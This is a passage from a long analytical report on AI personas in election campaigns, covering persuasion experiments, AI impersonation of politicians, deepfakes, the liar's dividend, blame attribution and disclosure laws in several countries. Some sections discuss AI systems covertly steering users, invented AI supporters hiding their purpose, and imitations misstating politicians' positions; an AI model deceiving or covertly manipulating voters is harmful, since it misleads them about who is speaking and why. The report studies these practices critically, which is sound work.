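*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The conversations had typically lasted 14 minutes, which they say would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. A campaign that texts voters in spring could have little of the effect left by November.

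The gain could become a loss if the assumption about people who don't reply is wrong. If the AI penalty turned one in 1,000 of them against the candidate, she would lose 990 votes, more than every gain in the table except the two largest. Nobody has measured whether this happens, and the opening text might equally remind some of her supporters to vote.

Even the higher totals would decide only a very close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes. A gain of 500 votes for Al Gore would have overturned that result if at least 38 of them had come from Bush's supporters, because a vote taken from Bush changes the margin by two and any other new vote changes it by one. Joe Biden won Wisconsin in 2020 by 20,682 votes, so 10,342 people would have had to switch sides to reverse the result. At 2.1 switches per 100 conversations, that would take about 49 million texts in a state with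 fewer than six million residents. Even at 21 per 100, it would take almost five million. Chris Taylor won her seat on the Wisconsin court by a large margin, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, and the roughly 10,000 conversations held on her behalf almost certainly did not decide the race.

Texting could be worthwhile for a campaign even if it didn't swing the election, as long as the votes were cheap. If a million texts gained 210 votes, each text could cost no more than about two cents, including the AI, to match the cost study's figure of $100 per vote for advertising.

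Campaigns might also do better by getting their existing supporters to act. In the experiments on political action by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, mainly among people who already sympathised with the cause. Supplying information about the issue changed opinions most but was the least effective way to get signatures, so the most persuasive chatbot may not win the most votes. But participants could sign within minutes of the conversation, and voting takes more effort.

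### What carries over to political personas

The field experiment is most informative about a company that secretly changes a popular assistant. Such a company would have few chances to influence voters in an election. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7 per cent concerned the midterms. People who raise politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

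An AI campaign agent can argue at length without waiting for an opening, so a conversation with it is closer to the open one in the experiment than to the hidden remarks. But participants had used the assistant for weeks and had their own reasons to return to it, whereas a campaign's text comes from a stranger. The assistant and the campaign agent both depend on people choosing to talk to them, and this part of the result probably applies to campaigns. The 0.034 figure does not, because it describes brief remarks about one little-discussed policy. The researchers would expect such remarks to have an even smaller effect when they are about a well-known candidate.

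The experiment gives no direct evidence about AI doubles. The hidden arm is more like an invented supporter, since both conceal their purpose. But an invented supporter can start the conversation and keep returning to its subject, as "John" did with Jessica for three days. The small effect of the hidden remarks therefore doesn't justify assuming that invented supporters are harmless.

A government assistant for routine business, like the one Albanians use on e-Albania, would be closer to the experimental set-up. It could add a favourable remark about the government to an answer about a document. There is no evidence that Albania's assistant does this, but if it did, users who noticed would have less freedom to switch to a competitor.

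No campaign or research team appears to have published a randomised test of an AI persona inside a real campaign. The news reports on the Wisconsin texts mention no randomly chosen comparison group. The closest test is by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, who randomly assigned California voters either a chatbot called BallotBot or a digital voter guide in the weeks around the November 2024 election. BallotBot helped people answer detailed questions about the ballot measures and made them less overconfident, but it had no clear effect on whether they said they had voted or on which side they took. It provided neutral information and was not part of a campaign.

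Such a test could easily miss a real effect. Suppose a campaign texted a random 500,000 people and left another 500,000 alone. If 1 per cent replied and 2.1 per cent of those changed their vote, the average effect across the texted group would be 0.021 percentage points. The standard error would be about 0.1 points, nearly five times as large, even if the researchers knew how everyone had voted. They would do better to wait for 10,000 people to reply, then randomly assign half to the persuasive agent and half to neutral information. The standard error would then be about one point, and an effect of 2.1 points would be just detectable if everyone answered a survey afterwards. This design would still miss any votes the campaign lost among people who read the text but never replied.

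## Who is believed and who is blamed

Before voters can punish a politician for a false statement, they have to decide whether the politician made it. If an AI persona made it, they also have to decide whether to hold the politician responsible. Experiments have tested parts of both judgements, but rarely with a political persona.

### Telling a politician from an imitation

*LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) used 520 answers that 112 public figures had given on *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which a panel answers questions from the audience. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo impersonate each speaker and answer the same questions, with only the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article as a description.

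In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 British adults rated how likely the named speaker was to have given each answer (authenticity), how well it addressed the question and how logically it flowed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the three set-ups in the table. Participants believed every answer came from the programme, and learned only at the end that AI had written some of them.

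| What people saw | Authenticity | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| The real answer and the imitation side by side | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| One answer with the speaker's biography | 0.25 | Not rated | Not rated |

The numbers measure how strongly the ratings favoured the imitations, where 0 means no preference and 1 means that every difference favoured the imitation. People rated a real answer as less authentic when the researchers put a randomly chosen wrong name on it, so they were not simply accepting whatever they read.

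The real speakers were at a disadvantage because they were talking live on television. Herbold told 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures* that this made the comparison of coherence "a bit unfair". Participants read transcripts, so they had no voice or face to go by. Only half of the speakers were politicians. Each answer got as few as two ratings in each set-up, and agreement between raters was modest. The experiment shows what readers accept when they have no reason to suspect AI, not how well they would do after a warning. It also did not measure how anyone would vote.

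For accountability, the content of the imitations matters more than their polish. Participants thought that about half of the imitations differed in content from the real answers. The researchers examined 50 of these and found that 13 took a different position from the speaker's. From this they estimate that about 13 per cent of all the imitations did so, though the sample is small and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 19 per cent. Authenticity ratings were barely related to whether the content matched, so readers had little chance of noticing when an imitation misrepresented the politician's position.

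In another 14 of the 50 cases, the imitation answered the question and the real speaker did not. A voter who read only the imitation might think the politician had been more frank than she was on air. A campaign's own AI double can draw on the candidate's platform, so it should misstate positions less often than a model given a paragraph from Wikipedia, but it could just as easily make an evasive candidate look forthcoming.

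Fakes made to discredit a politician can lead voters to punish someone who did nothing wrong. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation and affected how people intended to vote. Crudely edited videos did as much harm as AI-generated ones, while text-only fakes did no substantial damage. Text-only fakes had more effect in an Irish experiment described in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025). An undergraduate's deepfakes made people less willing to vote for the politicians they targeted, but the same false stories in plain text were often just as effective.

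Recognising a fake does not fully protect its target. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that support fell even when viewers suspected the footage was fake, and that standard fact-checks did not repair all the damage. These experiments used finished videos and texts, so they don't show whether a hostile AI double that answers people's questions would do more harm.

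### Blame for officials who rely on software

Many legal scholars and ethicists have worried that an official who follows a computer's advice can pass on the blame if the decision turns out badly. In 2021 and 2022, researchers tested this with about 4,200 Americans in three samples. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In different versions, the judge decided alone, agreed with an algorithm that recommended probation, or overruled one that recommended prison.

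In the first two samples, following the algorithm increased the blame placed on the judge by 9 points on a scale converted to run from 0 to 100, and overruling it increased blame by about 6. The differences in the third sample were in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance. Advice from a human probation officer had similar effects. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result, and their willingness to vote for the judge did not change.

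Some participants seem to have thought that a judge who follows an algorithm neglects part of the job. One commented, "they hold the office". The researchers estimated that this view explained about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm in the third sample, though they warn that the estimate is not very robust. Participants with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about a third more for overruling the algorithm than those with the least trust.

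The judge still made the final decision, as Albania's procurement commission is supposed to do with Diella's help. A campaign that lets an AI agent talk to voters approves none of the agent's messages. If people blame officials for handing over their judgement, they might blame such a campaign even more. But they may also expect a judge to take more care over a sentence than a candidate over a text message.

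### Blame in conversation

Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, found that AI reduced the blame people put on a human. The term "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, originally described people, such as pilots, who take the blame when an automated system fails. Hohenstein and Jung use it for the reverse case, in which people blame the software.

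In one experiment, 113 students exchanged text messages with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. Each pair had to agree on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner cooperated in some chats and refused to agree in others. Some pairs used WhatsApp, while others used Google Allo, which suggested AI-written replies.

After a failed chat, students who had used WhatsApp assigned 83.5 per cent of the responsibility to their partner. Students who had used Allo, which offered AI-suggested messages, assigned their partner 64 per cent, put some of the responsibility on the AI and trusted their partner more. Responsibility did not shift when the chats succeeded. The partner had followed a script and never used the AI's suggestions, so the students partly excused a person for words that AI had not written. If voters react the same way, a campaign could benefit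 from the mere possibility that AI was involved.

The two studies measured responsibility differently, which may explain part of the contrast with the judge. The students had to divide 100 per cent of the responsibility, and only those using Allo could assign some to an AI, so any share for the AI reduced the share left for the humans. The Americans who read about the judge rated each party separately, so they could blame one without blaming another less. An election is more like the second case, since a voter can be angry with a chatbot and still vote against the candidate. The higher trust in partners on Allo suggests that the format of the question does not fully explain the students' leniency. But the Allo study covered only 98 chats, about 24 in each group, and the two apps may have differed in other ways.

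In two studies with 399 people, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues found that people learn less about a sender's moral character from a message labelled as AI-assisted (*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*). The label made senders seem less warm when they gave thanks or apologised, but not when they boasted or made accusations. A candidate who uses a persona might therefore lose some of the goodwill from apologising, yet look no worse for attacking an opponent than if she had written the attack herself. However, the studies used imagined scenarios and did not involve campaigns.

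### Crying "fake"

A politician can also escape blame by claiming that a genuine recording was made by AI. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether this works in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between 2021 and 2022. Participants read a transcript or watched a video of one of four real scandals, in which a politician who had since left office made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some then read an invented response from the politician, while others read none.

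The researchers wrote two versions of the claim that the story was fake. One stressed that nobody can be sure what is true any more, and the other accused political opponents of a smear. To measure support, they asked whether people would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

When the scandal was reported in text, both false claims raised support for the politician compared with no response, the appeal to uncertainty by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of people who read no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a false claim. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile to the politician.

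The claims mostly failed when people had watched the video. Only one of four tests found a gain, which came from the attack on opponents in November 2022. The result may reflect growing awareness of deepfakes, because the share of participants who had never heard of them had fallen from 22 to 8 per cent since the first experiment. But that survey also took place just after an election, when party loyalty may have been stronger.

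*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found a much larger effect with video. In early 2024, 182 people in Germany, mostly students, watched a real clip of one of two American state politicians speaking with a slur. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale.

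| Evidence of the scandal | Alternative response | Gain from crying "fake", in standard deviations | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Silence | 0.17 to 0.21 | Schiff and colleagues |
| Text | Apology | 0.10 | Schiff and colleagues |
| Text | Plain denial | 0.06, possibly due to chance | Schiff and colleagues |
| Video | Silence | No clear gain in three tests, 0.14 in a fourth | Schiff and colleagues |
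| Video | Apology | About 1.0 | Grohmann and colleagues |

The two sets of video results don't necessarily conflict, because an apology for a scandal also confirms it. The German experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the lie helping and how much from the apology hurting. Belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap. The participants also knew little about the politicians and could not vote for them.

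A politician who called the story misinformation did not do significantly better than one who just said it was untrue. This comparison casts the most doubt on the idea that AI has given liars a new advantage, because politicians may be gaining about as much from denial as they always have. Schiff and colleagues note another possibility, that even a simple denial now works better because people expect to meet fakes. In a further experiment, fact-checking eliminated the gain, so the tactic depends partly on the story not being checked quickly.

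Most AI campaign agents leave a text record. If an agent makes a false promise, the voter's proof is usually a screenshot, which anyone can forge. The campaign could deny the exchange, and the experiments suggest that a written record is easier to deny than a video. But a reporter who obtained the original messages could disprove the denial.

### Recent cases

On 2 September 2025, a reporter asked Donald Trump about a video of someone throwing objects from a White House window, and he called it "probably A.I." (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*). Hours earlier, his staff had told news outlets that it showed a contractor doing maintenance (San Mateo Daily Journal). Trump added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." AM 920 The Answer's *The president blamed AI and embraced doing so* describes Venezuela's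 communications minister doing much the same that day.

Some claims of this kind are hard to check. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of spreading AI-generated images but did not identify the images, according to *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026). Fake and genuine images can circulate together, so he may have been right about some images while casting doubt on genuine ones.

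Nobody measured whether these statements changed anyone's opinion of the speaker. A similar claim seems to have failed in Sudan, where the politician Mubarak Ardol said in July 2023 that AI had produced a recording of him. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analyses replies to him. Most commenters didn't believe him, citing his reputation and the recording's inside jokes and local slang, which they thought AI could not yet imitate. People who comment on a politician's post are not typical voters, but the case suggests that the excuse works less well for someone the public already distrusts. The argument about slang is also weaker now, since models have become much better at imitating how people talk.

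### Shield or liability

An AI persona probably protects a politician most when she can deny that it was hers or that it said what a voter reports. Voters know that a stranger could have made a convincing imitation, and false denials of written evidence have worked in experiments. An official persona protects her less. If the AI double on a candidate's website makes a false promise, she can truthfully say that software wrote it, but she chose the software and put her name on it.

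The evidence leans towards a persona being a liability for a campaign that openly runs it. The AI penalty lowers people's opinion of the organisation before anything has gone wrong, and following an algorithm did not reduce the blame on the judge in the American experiments. The main evidence on the other side is the students' leniency towards their chat partners, but that comes from a small experiment about strangers with no public duties. The risk of open use gives dishonest campaigns a reason to distance themselves from their personas, for example by leaving them to an outside group.

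Candidates from established parties may face little penalty in either case. In the study by Jungherr and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans agreed more strongly that their own party's deceptive use of AI broke the rules of campaigning, but they did not view the party less favourably. The researchers also found no substantial change in any group when they used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect above a chosen size. However, the study measured favourability towards the party, and voters could punish the candidate while still liking the party.

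### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied whether a political persona's statement was true or false and then measured how much voters punished the candidate. Such an experiment would need at least four groups. In two, a human volunteer would tell a voter something about the candidate's plans, and in the other two, an AI campaign agent would say the same thing. Participants in one group of each pair would learn that the statement was true, and those in the other would learn that it was false.

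Let T be the candidate's vote share after a true statement and F the share after a false one. The protection that the persona gives the candidate is

(T − F with the volunteer) − (T − F with the AI agent).

A positive result would mean that the lie lost the candidate fewer votes when AI told it, and a negative result would mean that it lost her more. The groups with true statements are essential because the AI penalty can lower her vote even when the statement is true. In an invented example, the volunteer's true statement leaves the candidate with 50 per cent of the vote and the AI agent's with 46, while the false statement leaves her with 38 in both cases. The lie therefore loses her 12 points with the volunteer and only 8 with the AI agent, a difference that would be missed by comparing only the false statements. A candidate who already used AI would have less reason to stop it lying,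 even though switching from volunteers to AI would not have gained her any votes.

Further groups could test how voters react when, after the false statement, the campaign says nothing, blames a malfunction, apologises or claims that the voter forged the screenshot. The researchers should ask about blame for the candidate, her staff, the vendor and the AI separately, so that blaming one doesn't automatically excuse another. They should also repeat the test with an AI double and with an agent run by an outside committee, because voters may treat a candidate's own voice differently from a message she never approved.

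This would take a large sample. If the race is close to even, the standard error of the protection estimate is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of people in each group. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting 10 points of protection, researchers would need about 780 people in each of the four groups, about 3,100 in all. Detecting 5 points would take about 12,500 people in all, fewer than took part in the experiments on the liar's dividend.

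A primary between fictional candidates would be the best place to start, because party loyalty could not hide the effect and nobody would be lying to voters about a real election. However, participants in this design would learn about the lie from the researchers. To find out how often voters catch a lie themselves, researchers would have to let some participants talk with the persona, check its answers and report false ones.

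## What disclosure laws require

Most laws on AI personas require an identity disclosure, a notice that the speaker is an AI or that the content is AI-generated. Sponsor disclosure rules are older, and legislators wrote most of them for advertisements and phone calls, not conversations. Some countries also ban certain personas, at least close to an election. None of the rules in the table requires a full intent disclosure, which would reveal a campaign's instructions to its AI system.

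| Rule | What it requires | Who must comply | Penalty | Personas it reaches | Personas it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI identity | Suppliers of chatbots, and anyone who publishes deepfakes | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | All four kinds, if they converse with people | None by design, but it doesn't reveal the principal |
| California's bot law | AI identity | Anyone who uses a bot online to deceive voters | None in the section itself | Invented supporters on social media | Probably agents that text |
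| North Dakota's 2025 law | AI identity | Whoever produces the political content | None in the section itself | Doubles and agents with a human face or voice | Agents that only write |
| New Jersey's bill (not yet law) | AI identity | Presumably the chatbot's operator | $6,000, then $12,000 | Campaign agents, by text or voice | Personas that don't inform voters about elections or candidates |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Sponsor and targeting | Sponsors, advertising firms and publishers | Up to 6% of annual income or turnover | Personas in paid advertisements | Chatbots |
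| US robocall rules | Sponsor, and usually prior consent | Whoever starts the call | $500 to $1,500 a call in private lawsuits, plus official fines | Agents and doubles that phone people | Agents that text |
| Brazil's electoral rules | AI identity, plus bans | Whoever is responsible for the advertising | Removal, fines, loss of candidacy or office | Doubles and campaign agents | Invented supporters who avoid crimes and falsehoods |
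| South Korea's election law | Ban for 90 days before a vote | Anyone campaigning | Up to seven years in prison | Realistic doubles | Cartoons and agents that only write |
| Texas's 2019 law | Ban for 30 days before a vote | Whoever makes and distributes the video | Up to a year in jail | Deceptive videos of real people | Everything except video |

### Identity disclosure in Europe

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that chatbots must tell people they are interacting with AI, and that synthetic images, video and audio must carry clear labels and machine-readable marks. The European Commission's AI Office shares enforcement with national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor. According to the business federation Fedil, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover,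 whichever is higher.

The duty to identify a chatbot falls on its provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. If a politician in the EU offered something like AI Mark, the company that built it would have to make sure users knew it was AI, unless this was already obvious to a reasonably observant person. The politician would be a "deployer", and according to the law firm Cobalt, deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

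None of these duties requires anyone to name the campaign. The Wisconsin texts, which came from a self-described virtual assistant, would probably satisfy the chatbot rule even if they did not name Defend Our Courts.

The duty to identify chatbots started on time, but a law called the AI Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act. It gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to begin adding machine-readable marks. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the Omnibus also delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027.

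The second delay matters more for accountability, because the Act's high-risk list includes AI systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. Suppliers will have to build in automatic record-keeping and human oversight, and organisations that use the systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. Investigators could then check a voter's screenshot of a conversation with a persona against the logs. Until these rules apply, the Act entitles Europeans to know that a campaign's chatbot is AI but does not require the campaign to keep a record of the conversation.

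### American bot laws and text messages

The disclosure laws in California and North Dakota are narrower than the first-message duty that NPR described, and neither clearly covers text messages.

California's 2018 bot law (*Business and Professions Code section 17941*, on Public.Law) prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the person using the bot also means to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to influence a vote or a sale. A campaign could argue that a bot named Emma who describes the candidate's policies accurately does not break this law, because the campaign deceives voters only about Emma being a bot. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable under the section.

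The law also defines a bot as an automated account on a public-facing website or application, such as a social network. The fake conservatives that Linvill and Warren found on X fit that definition, but ordinary text messages probably don't. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* analyses a bill that would have gone much further by requiring all bots to identify themselves before any interaction and to answer truthfully when people asked whether they were bots. The committee also proposed adding an explicit means of enforcement. The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2, but a Senate committee held it back in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

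North Dakota's law took effect that month. *House Bill No. 1167* (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, 2025) requires political content that uses AI to "visually or audibly impersonate a human" to carry a prominent notice reading "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE". An AI phone volunteer with a human voice would need the notice, but a texting agent probably would not, because the law exempts content that uses AI solely to generate text.

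A New Jersey bill would require a disclosure notice on chatbots that give voters information about elections or about a candidate's record, positions or qualifications (O'Toole Scrivo, *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations*, 2026). The notice would have to appear before the content and be hard for later users to remove. The requirement would apply even to school-board races, where few campaigns have lawyers to check their software. Like the California and North Dakota laws, the bill would not require the chatbot to name whoever deployed it. It went to the Assembly's appropriations committee in May 2026 (LegiList, *A 4729*, 2026).

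### Who paid for the message

EU Regulation 2024/900, which has applied since October 2025, requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors. If a sponsor uses personal data to choose who sees an advertisement, people must also be told the main criteria and the logic behind the selection. Of the rules in the table, this comes closest to disclosing intent, because people learn something about why a campaign chose them, though not what the campaign wants them to believe.

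Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) point out in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that the regulation does not govern chatbots. A publisher can attach a notice to an advertisement because the advertisement is finished before anyone sees it, whereas a chatbot composes its arguments during the conversation. A paid advertisement inviting people to chat would need to name its sponsor, but the sponsor might not have to be named in the conversation that followed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose applying the regulation's approach to chatbots by disclosing their persuasive aim and instructions as well as the fact that they are AI.

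American voters are used to seeing "paid for by" on political advertisements. But in 2002 the Federal Election Commission advised a company called Target Wireless that campaign text messages could omit the notice, because phones then limited them to 160 characters. Phones now handle much longer messages, and an AI agent can send several in a row, so lack of space is no longer a good reason to leave out the sponsor. States set their own rules for races such as Wisconsin's.

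Phone calls have stricter rules. A 1991 federal law generally requires anyone calling a mobile phone with an artificial or recorded voice to have the recipient's consent, and the message must begin by identifying whoever is responsible for the call. On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The ruling applies to honest campaigns as well as fraudsters, but not to AI agents that only write, which gives campaigns a legal reason to text people instead of calling them.

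California also has a rule for automatic calls that play a recorded message. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a live human must first give the name, address and telephone number of the organisation behind the call, and ask whether the person consents to hear the recording. The human must also disclose any artificial voice. The rule combines an identity disclosure with an unusually complete sponsor disclosure. It is unclear whether it applies to an AI caller that converses, since such a caller has no recording to play.

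### The New Hampshire calls

Calls in a clone of Joe Biden's voice went out two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024. Their caller ID falsely showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic Party chair who was helping a campaign for Biden. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer had also worked for Dean Phillips, whose campaign said it knew nothing about the calls. A month after the primary, the magician told NBC News about his part.

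The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, which was already illegal. It did not issue its ruling on AI voices until after the calls. Lingo Telecom, a company that carried the calls, paid $1 million to settle its own case. New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025.

An identity rule would have done little to stop Kramer, because the calls depended on people believing the voice was Biden's. Investigators caught him by tracing the calls and finding people who knew about them. His case also shows that a penalty can depend heavily on how the law defines the offence. The FCC could prove that the caller ID number was false without deciding whether the recording had kept anyone from voting.

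### Brazil's rules on talking to candidates

Brazil has gone further than the EU or any American state in regulating conversation with AI personas. Its Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral) writes detailed rules for campaign advertising and judges disputes about them, and its main AI provisions are in *Resolução Nº 23.732* (2024). Campaigns must prominently disclose synthetic images or sound and name the technology used. The same duty applies to chatbots and avatars that communicate with voters. The resolution also bans any simulated conversation with a candidate or another real person.

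A Brazilian campaign may use a labelled AI volunteer with an invented name, but not something like AI Anno or the Dean Machine, even if clearly labelled, because those let voters talk with a copy of the candidate. Training slides from the regional electoral court TRE-MT define permissible avatars as fictional characters, humanlike or not, that campaigns create to communicate.

The resolution separately bans deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person depicted gave permission. Penalties can include fines and loss of the candidacy or of the office won. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral rejected an appeal over a deepfake in Fortaleza's 2024 mayoral race, in a case that led to a fine (*Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118*, 2026). The judgment came in May 2026, more than a year after the election.

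Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026) reports that the court's ruling on the Bolsonaro avatar exempts stylised avatars and caricatures from the deepfake ban. A cartoon of a candidate would therefore probably not count as a deepfake, but it would still break the ban on simulated conversation if voters could chat with it.

The court had already tightened its rules in March, in the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução Nº 23.755* (2026):

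- Nobody may publish or promote new synthetic content showing a candidate or public figure from 72 hours before voting ends until 24 hours after, even with a label.
- If a complainant would find it too hard to prove manipulation, a judge may require the accused to show how they used AI and that the information is true.
- Companies that offer AI systems may not let them recommend or rank candidates, even when a user asks.
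- Judges may order the removal of fake or automated profiles that repeatedly commit electoral crimes or spread serious falsehoods about the election.

Shifting the burden of proof to the campaign could help voters and opponents who have only a screenshot or a copy of a video, because the campaign has the original files and knows how it made them. But an innocent campaign could also have to prove that a recording is genuine, so the fairness of this power depends largely on judges using it sparingly.

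The ban on recommendations seems aimed at general assistants such as ChatGPT. It is hard to enforce because a model can generate an endorsement whenever a user asks for one. Telecom Live's *Chatbots at the ballot box* reports that six months before October's election, chatbots were still answering questions about who the best candidate was. The rule on fake profiles also has a large gap, because an invented supporter can stay online if it praises a candidate without breaking the law or spreading falsehoods.

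South Korea relies more on timing. Since 29 January 2024 it has banned realistic AI-generated images, audio and video from campaigning during the 90 days before an election, and it requires labels on them at other times. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, roughly $35,000. The National Election Commission found 129 violations in less than three weeks after the ban took effect. The ban is easier to apply than Brazil's rules on advertising because the commission doesn't have to decide whether a labelled deepfake misled anyone. But it also prevents candidates from campaigning with AI doubles they have openly approved, at the time when voters are most likely to have questions.

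### The Talarico advertisements

The United States has no federal rule written specifically for AI in political advertisements. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to create one and explained that an existing ban on fraudulently speaking for another candidate applies to any technology. By October 2026, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had counted more than 200 AI-generated advertisements in the midterm campaign (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*).

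In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an 85-second AI-generated video of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. The fake Talarico read out his real social media posts from years earlier and added approving comments that he does not appear to have made. IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico* reports that the words "AI GENERATED" appeared in small text in a bottom corner for most of the video. Hany Farid, who studies digital forgeries at Berkeley, called the video "hyper-realistic" and doubted that most people would immediately recognise it as fake.

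The committee faced little legal risk under disclosure law. The video appeared well outside the 30-day period of Texas's ban, and no federal rule set a size for the label. Viewers could not have told from even a large label which words were Talarico's own, because everything in his voice was AI-generated, including the accurate quotations.

Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, later released another AI video, in which Talarico appears to rewrite the Book of Genesis. Dale Leal reports that the AI notice appeared only after 20 seconds. Someone who scrolled past before then would have seen an unlabelled fake. Texas's ban covers only videos made with intent to deceive, so a campaign could argue that even a late notice, which viewers may miss, shows it had no such intent.

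### The free-speech objection

American courts give political speech their strongest protection, which covers satire and much false speech. Critics of deepfake laws argue that officials should not decide which campaign messages are deceptive, because those officials often have a stake in the result. They also object that a compulsory label changes what a speaker wanted to express, and that a joke can fail if it has to begin with an explanation. In their view, opponents can answer a misleading video with their own speech, and defamation and fraud laws already cover the worst cases.

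A federal judge in California largely accepted these arguments. Christopher Kohls had used an AI voice to parody a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, and he sued over a 2024 state law on deceptive election content. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law. The law allowed parody only with a label, and Mendez found the required label would have filled Kohls's entire screen. In August 2025 he struck down the law for violating the First Amendment. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

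California's legislature has since tried again with a new law on deceptive election media. LegiScan's *CA AB686* (2026) records that the governor approved it on 19 September 2026, after the Assembly voted for it 63 to 14.

Supporters of regulation reply that disclosure leaves speakers free to say anything, and that listeners have an interest in knowing who is speaking. The Supreme Court has accepted a version of this argument for sponsors. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), it struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld, by eight votes to one, rules requiring political advertisements to identify who was responsible for them. It had given individuals more protection in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), when it ruled for a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets about a school tax.

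These cases suggest that courts would be more likely to uphold a sponsor notice for a committee that pays for thousands of AI conversations than for someone who runs a single bot as a hobby. The objection about satire is also much weaker for a texting agent that answers questions about a candidate's record, since it is not a parody. Short factual notices should be easier to defend than bans, provided they don't crowd out the message.

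A requirement to disclose an AI agent's intent would be harder to defend. A campaign's instructions to its agent may reveal its strategy, including which voters it considers persuadable and which subjects it wants to avoid, so having to publish them word for word would burden the campaign more than having to give its name. A one-line statement that the agent's purpose is to win votes for Chris Taylor would be less intrusive, but it would omit how the agent had been told to win them.

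### Who answers for the words

Voters have the clearest right to learn who is responsible for an AI agent when it calls them in the United States. If the agent texts them instead, they may be entitled to know only that it is AI, and in most states not even that. In the EU, voters are entitled to know that a chatbot is AI, but they can count on seeing a sponsor's name only if they reached the chatbot through a paid advertisement.

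A sponsor's name also doesn't show whether the candidate stands behind what the agent writes. An outside committee can identify itself truthfully while the candidate disclaims all control over it, as Taylor's campaign did in Wisconsin. Brazil can punish candidates for illegal personas, but it requires the label to name the technology, not a person responsible for mistakes.

None of these rules requires a campaign to say in advance whether it will honour its persona's answers. The notice on the Dean Machine's site would satisfy most identity rules, but a Georgian who got a wrong answer there would still not know whether Clark Dean was bound by it.

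## Experiments on whether disclosure works

A disclosure can be meant to weaken persuasion, help people identify the speaker correctly, or lead them to punish the principal. It may achieve one of these aims without the others. A voter might learn who sent a text and still find its argument convincing, or think worse of the sender without changing her mind about the policy.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran with 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU began requiring chatbots to be identified as such.

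### One chatbot, three disclosures

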